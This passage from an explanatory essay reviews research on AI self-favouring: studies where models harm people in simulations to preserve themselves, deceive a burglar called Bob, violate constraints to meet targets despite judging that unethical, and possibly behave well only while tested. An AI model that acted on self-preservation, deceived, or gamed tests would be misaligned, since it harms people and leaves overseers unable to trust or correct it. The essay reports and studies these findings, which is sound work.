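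*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) simulated a conflict between a model's survival and avoiding harm to people. In one baseline scenario, Gemini 2.0 Flash committed an average of 24.7 transgressions and Llama 3.3 70B committed 5.1, while Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B committed none. That last model still survived every time, so Gemini 2.0 Flash can't have needed all of its transgressions to survive. The differences also suggest that whether a language model harms others to preserve itself depends on the particular model and its training.

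### Making a model represent others as it represents itself

If self-favouring came from representing other people as less real than oneself, training a model to represent itself and others more similarly might reduce it. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, trained three language models this way and measured how often they deceived. In the main test, the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception.

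The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was recommending a room to "yourself" or to "Bob". They recorded the model's internal activity for each prompt, averaged the squared differences between the two prompts in each pair, and adjusted the model's weights to reduce that average. If three of the internal numbers were 2, 5 and 1 for "yourself" and 4, 5 and 0 for "Bob", the squared differences would be 4, 0 and 1, and the training would push their average down from 1.67.

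| Model | Deceptive answers before | After an instruction to be honest | After the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The effect is large, and in the two bigger models it carried over to a different story about a treasure hunt, where deception fell from about 100 per cent to zero. In Mistral, deception in that story hardly fell. But the training closely resembled the test. Someone recommending a room to herself would name the one with the expensive object, so a model that treats "Bob" like "yourself" will give Bob the honest answer whether or not it cares about him. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) also objects that the method relies mainly on intuition and on correctly finding where a model represents itself and others.

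The researchers checked that the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob by asking where he believed an object was when he and the model had seen it in different places. Before the training, all three models answered correctly every time. So as far as this simple check shows, misunderstanding his point of view wasn't why they deceived him. The training changed what they did without correcting any mistake about him. If it left them representing Bob's request as their own, it arguably made them slightly less accurate.

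Carauleanu and colleagues also compared two simple agents in a simulated game. The deceptive agent earned rewards for luring a partner into a trap, while the honest agent only had to reach a goal. The honest agent's internal activity changed less when the partner came into view, which the researchers counted as greater overlap between self and other. But the honest agent had no reason to notice its partner, whereas the deceptive agent had to watch the partner closely, so greater overlap in this game may have been a sign of indifference.

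### Calling an act wrong and doing it anyway

Language models also sometimes fail to act on their moral judgements. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) sets out a way to measure this. A model first judges a situation as an outside observer, then faces a matching situation as the agent, where the researchers record a definite action. They compare the action with the model's own judgement, so the test doesn't require agreement about ethics. The paper concludes that post-training determines whether models act on their judgements. If so, a model can have moral knowledge without the motive to act on it, and developers can supply that motive separately.

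*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put models under pressure to meet performance targets, then asked the same models to judge whether their own actions had been unethical.

| Model | Runs with serious misconduct | Runs it later judged unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 49 | 46 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29 | 26 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 23 | 22 |
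| GLM-5.1 | 20 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | none to judge |

Seven of the eleven models condemned at least 82 per cent of their own misconduct. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the gap between knowing and doing widens sharply when models act as independent agents.

These cases are a problem for the view that recognising a wrong is enough to prevent it. They don't clearly show an agent that knows it is doing wrong as it acts. A judge reads the whole record with one question in mind, whereas an agent pursuing a target may never consider that question, much as Ruth might forget the man in the next room. A stricter test would ask for the judgement immediately before the action. The models were also pursuing targets that someone had given them, so they are less like egoists than like an employee who falsifies sales figures to please his manager.

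### From present models to a superintelligence

Even perfectly consistent results would be weak evidence for or against Pearce's forecast, which doesn't apply to machines without feeling. He can attribute any self-favouring by GPT-4o to too little understanding, and if a later model weighs everyone equally, his critics can say that its developers trained it to.

Models' statements about their preferences are particularly hard to interpret, because models are trained first on the words of people, who often talk about protecting themselves, and then by developers, who reward modest and considerate answers. Either influence could lead a model to express concern or selfishness without having a stable goal. Behaviour in a test is somewhat better evidence, but a clever agent that suspected it was being tested might behave well until the test was over. Hao and Ho trained each version only once and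 scored choices in imaginary situations, and they don't claim that their models would actually try to copy themselves.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences and were more resistant to having them changed, which would help to preserve a selfish goal as much as a kind one. To test whether understanding reduces self-favouring, researchers would have to give a series of models the same training in values, vary only how much they knew about other minds, and find the point at which each would give up something of its own. If the weight given to others' interests rose steadily towards 1, Pearce would have evidence that models of that type become fairer as they learn. Even then, an engineer could use the most knowledgeable model only to make predictions for the robot whose goal is to get its own leg repaired.
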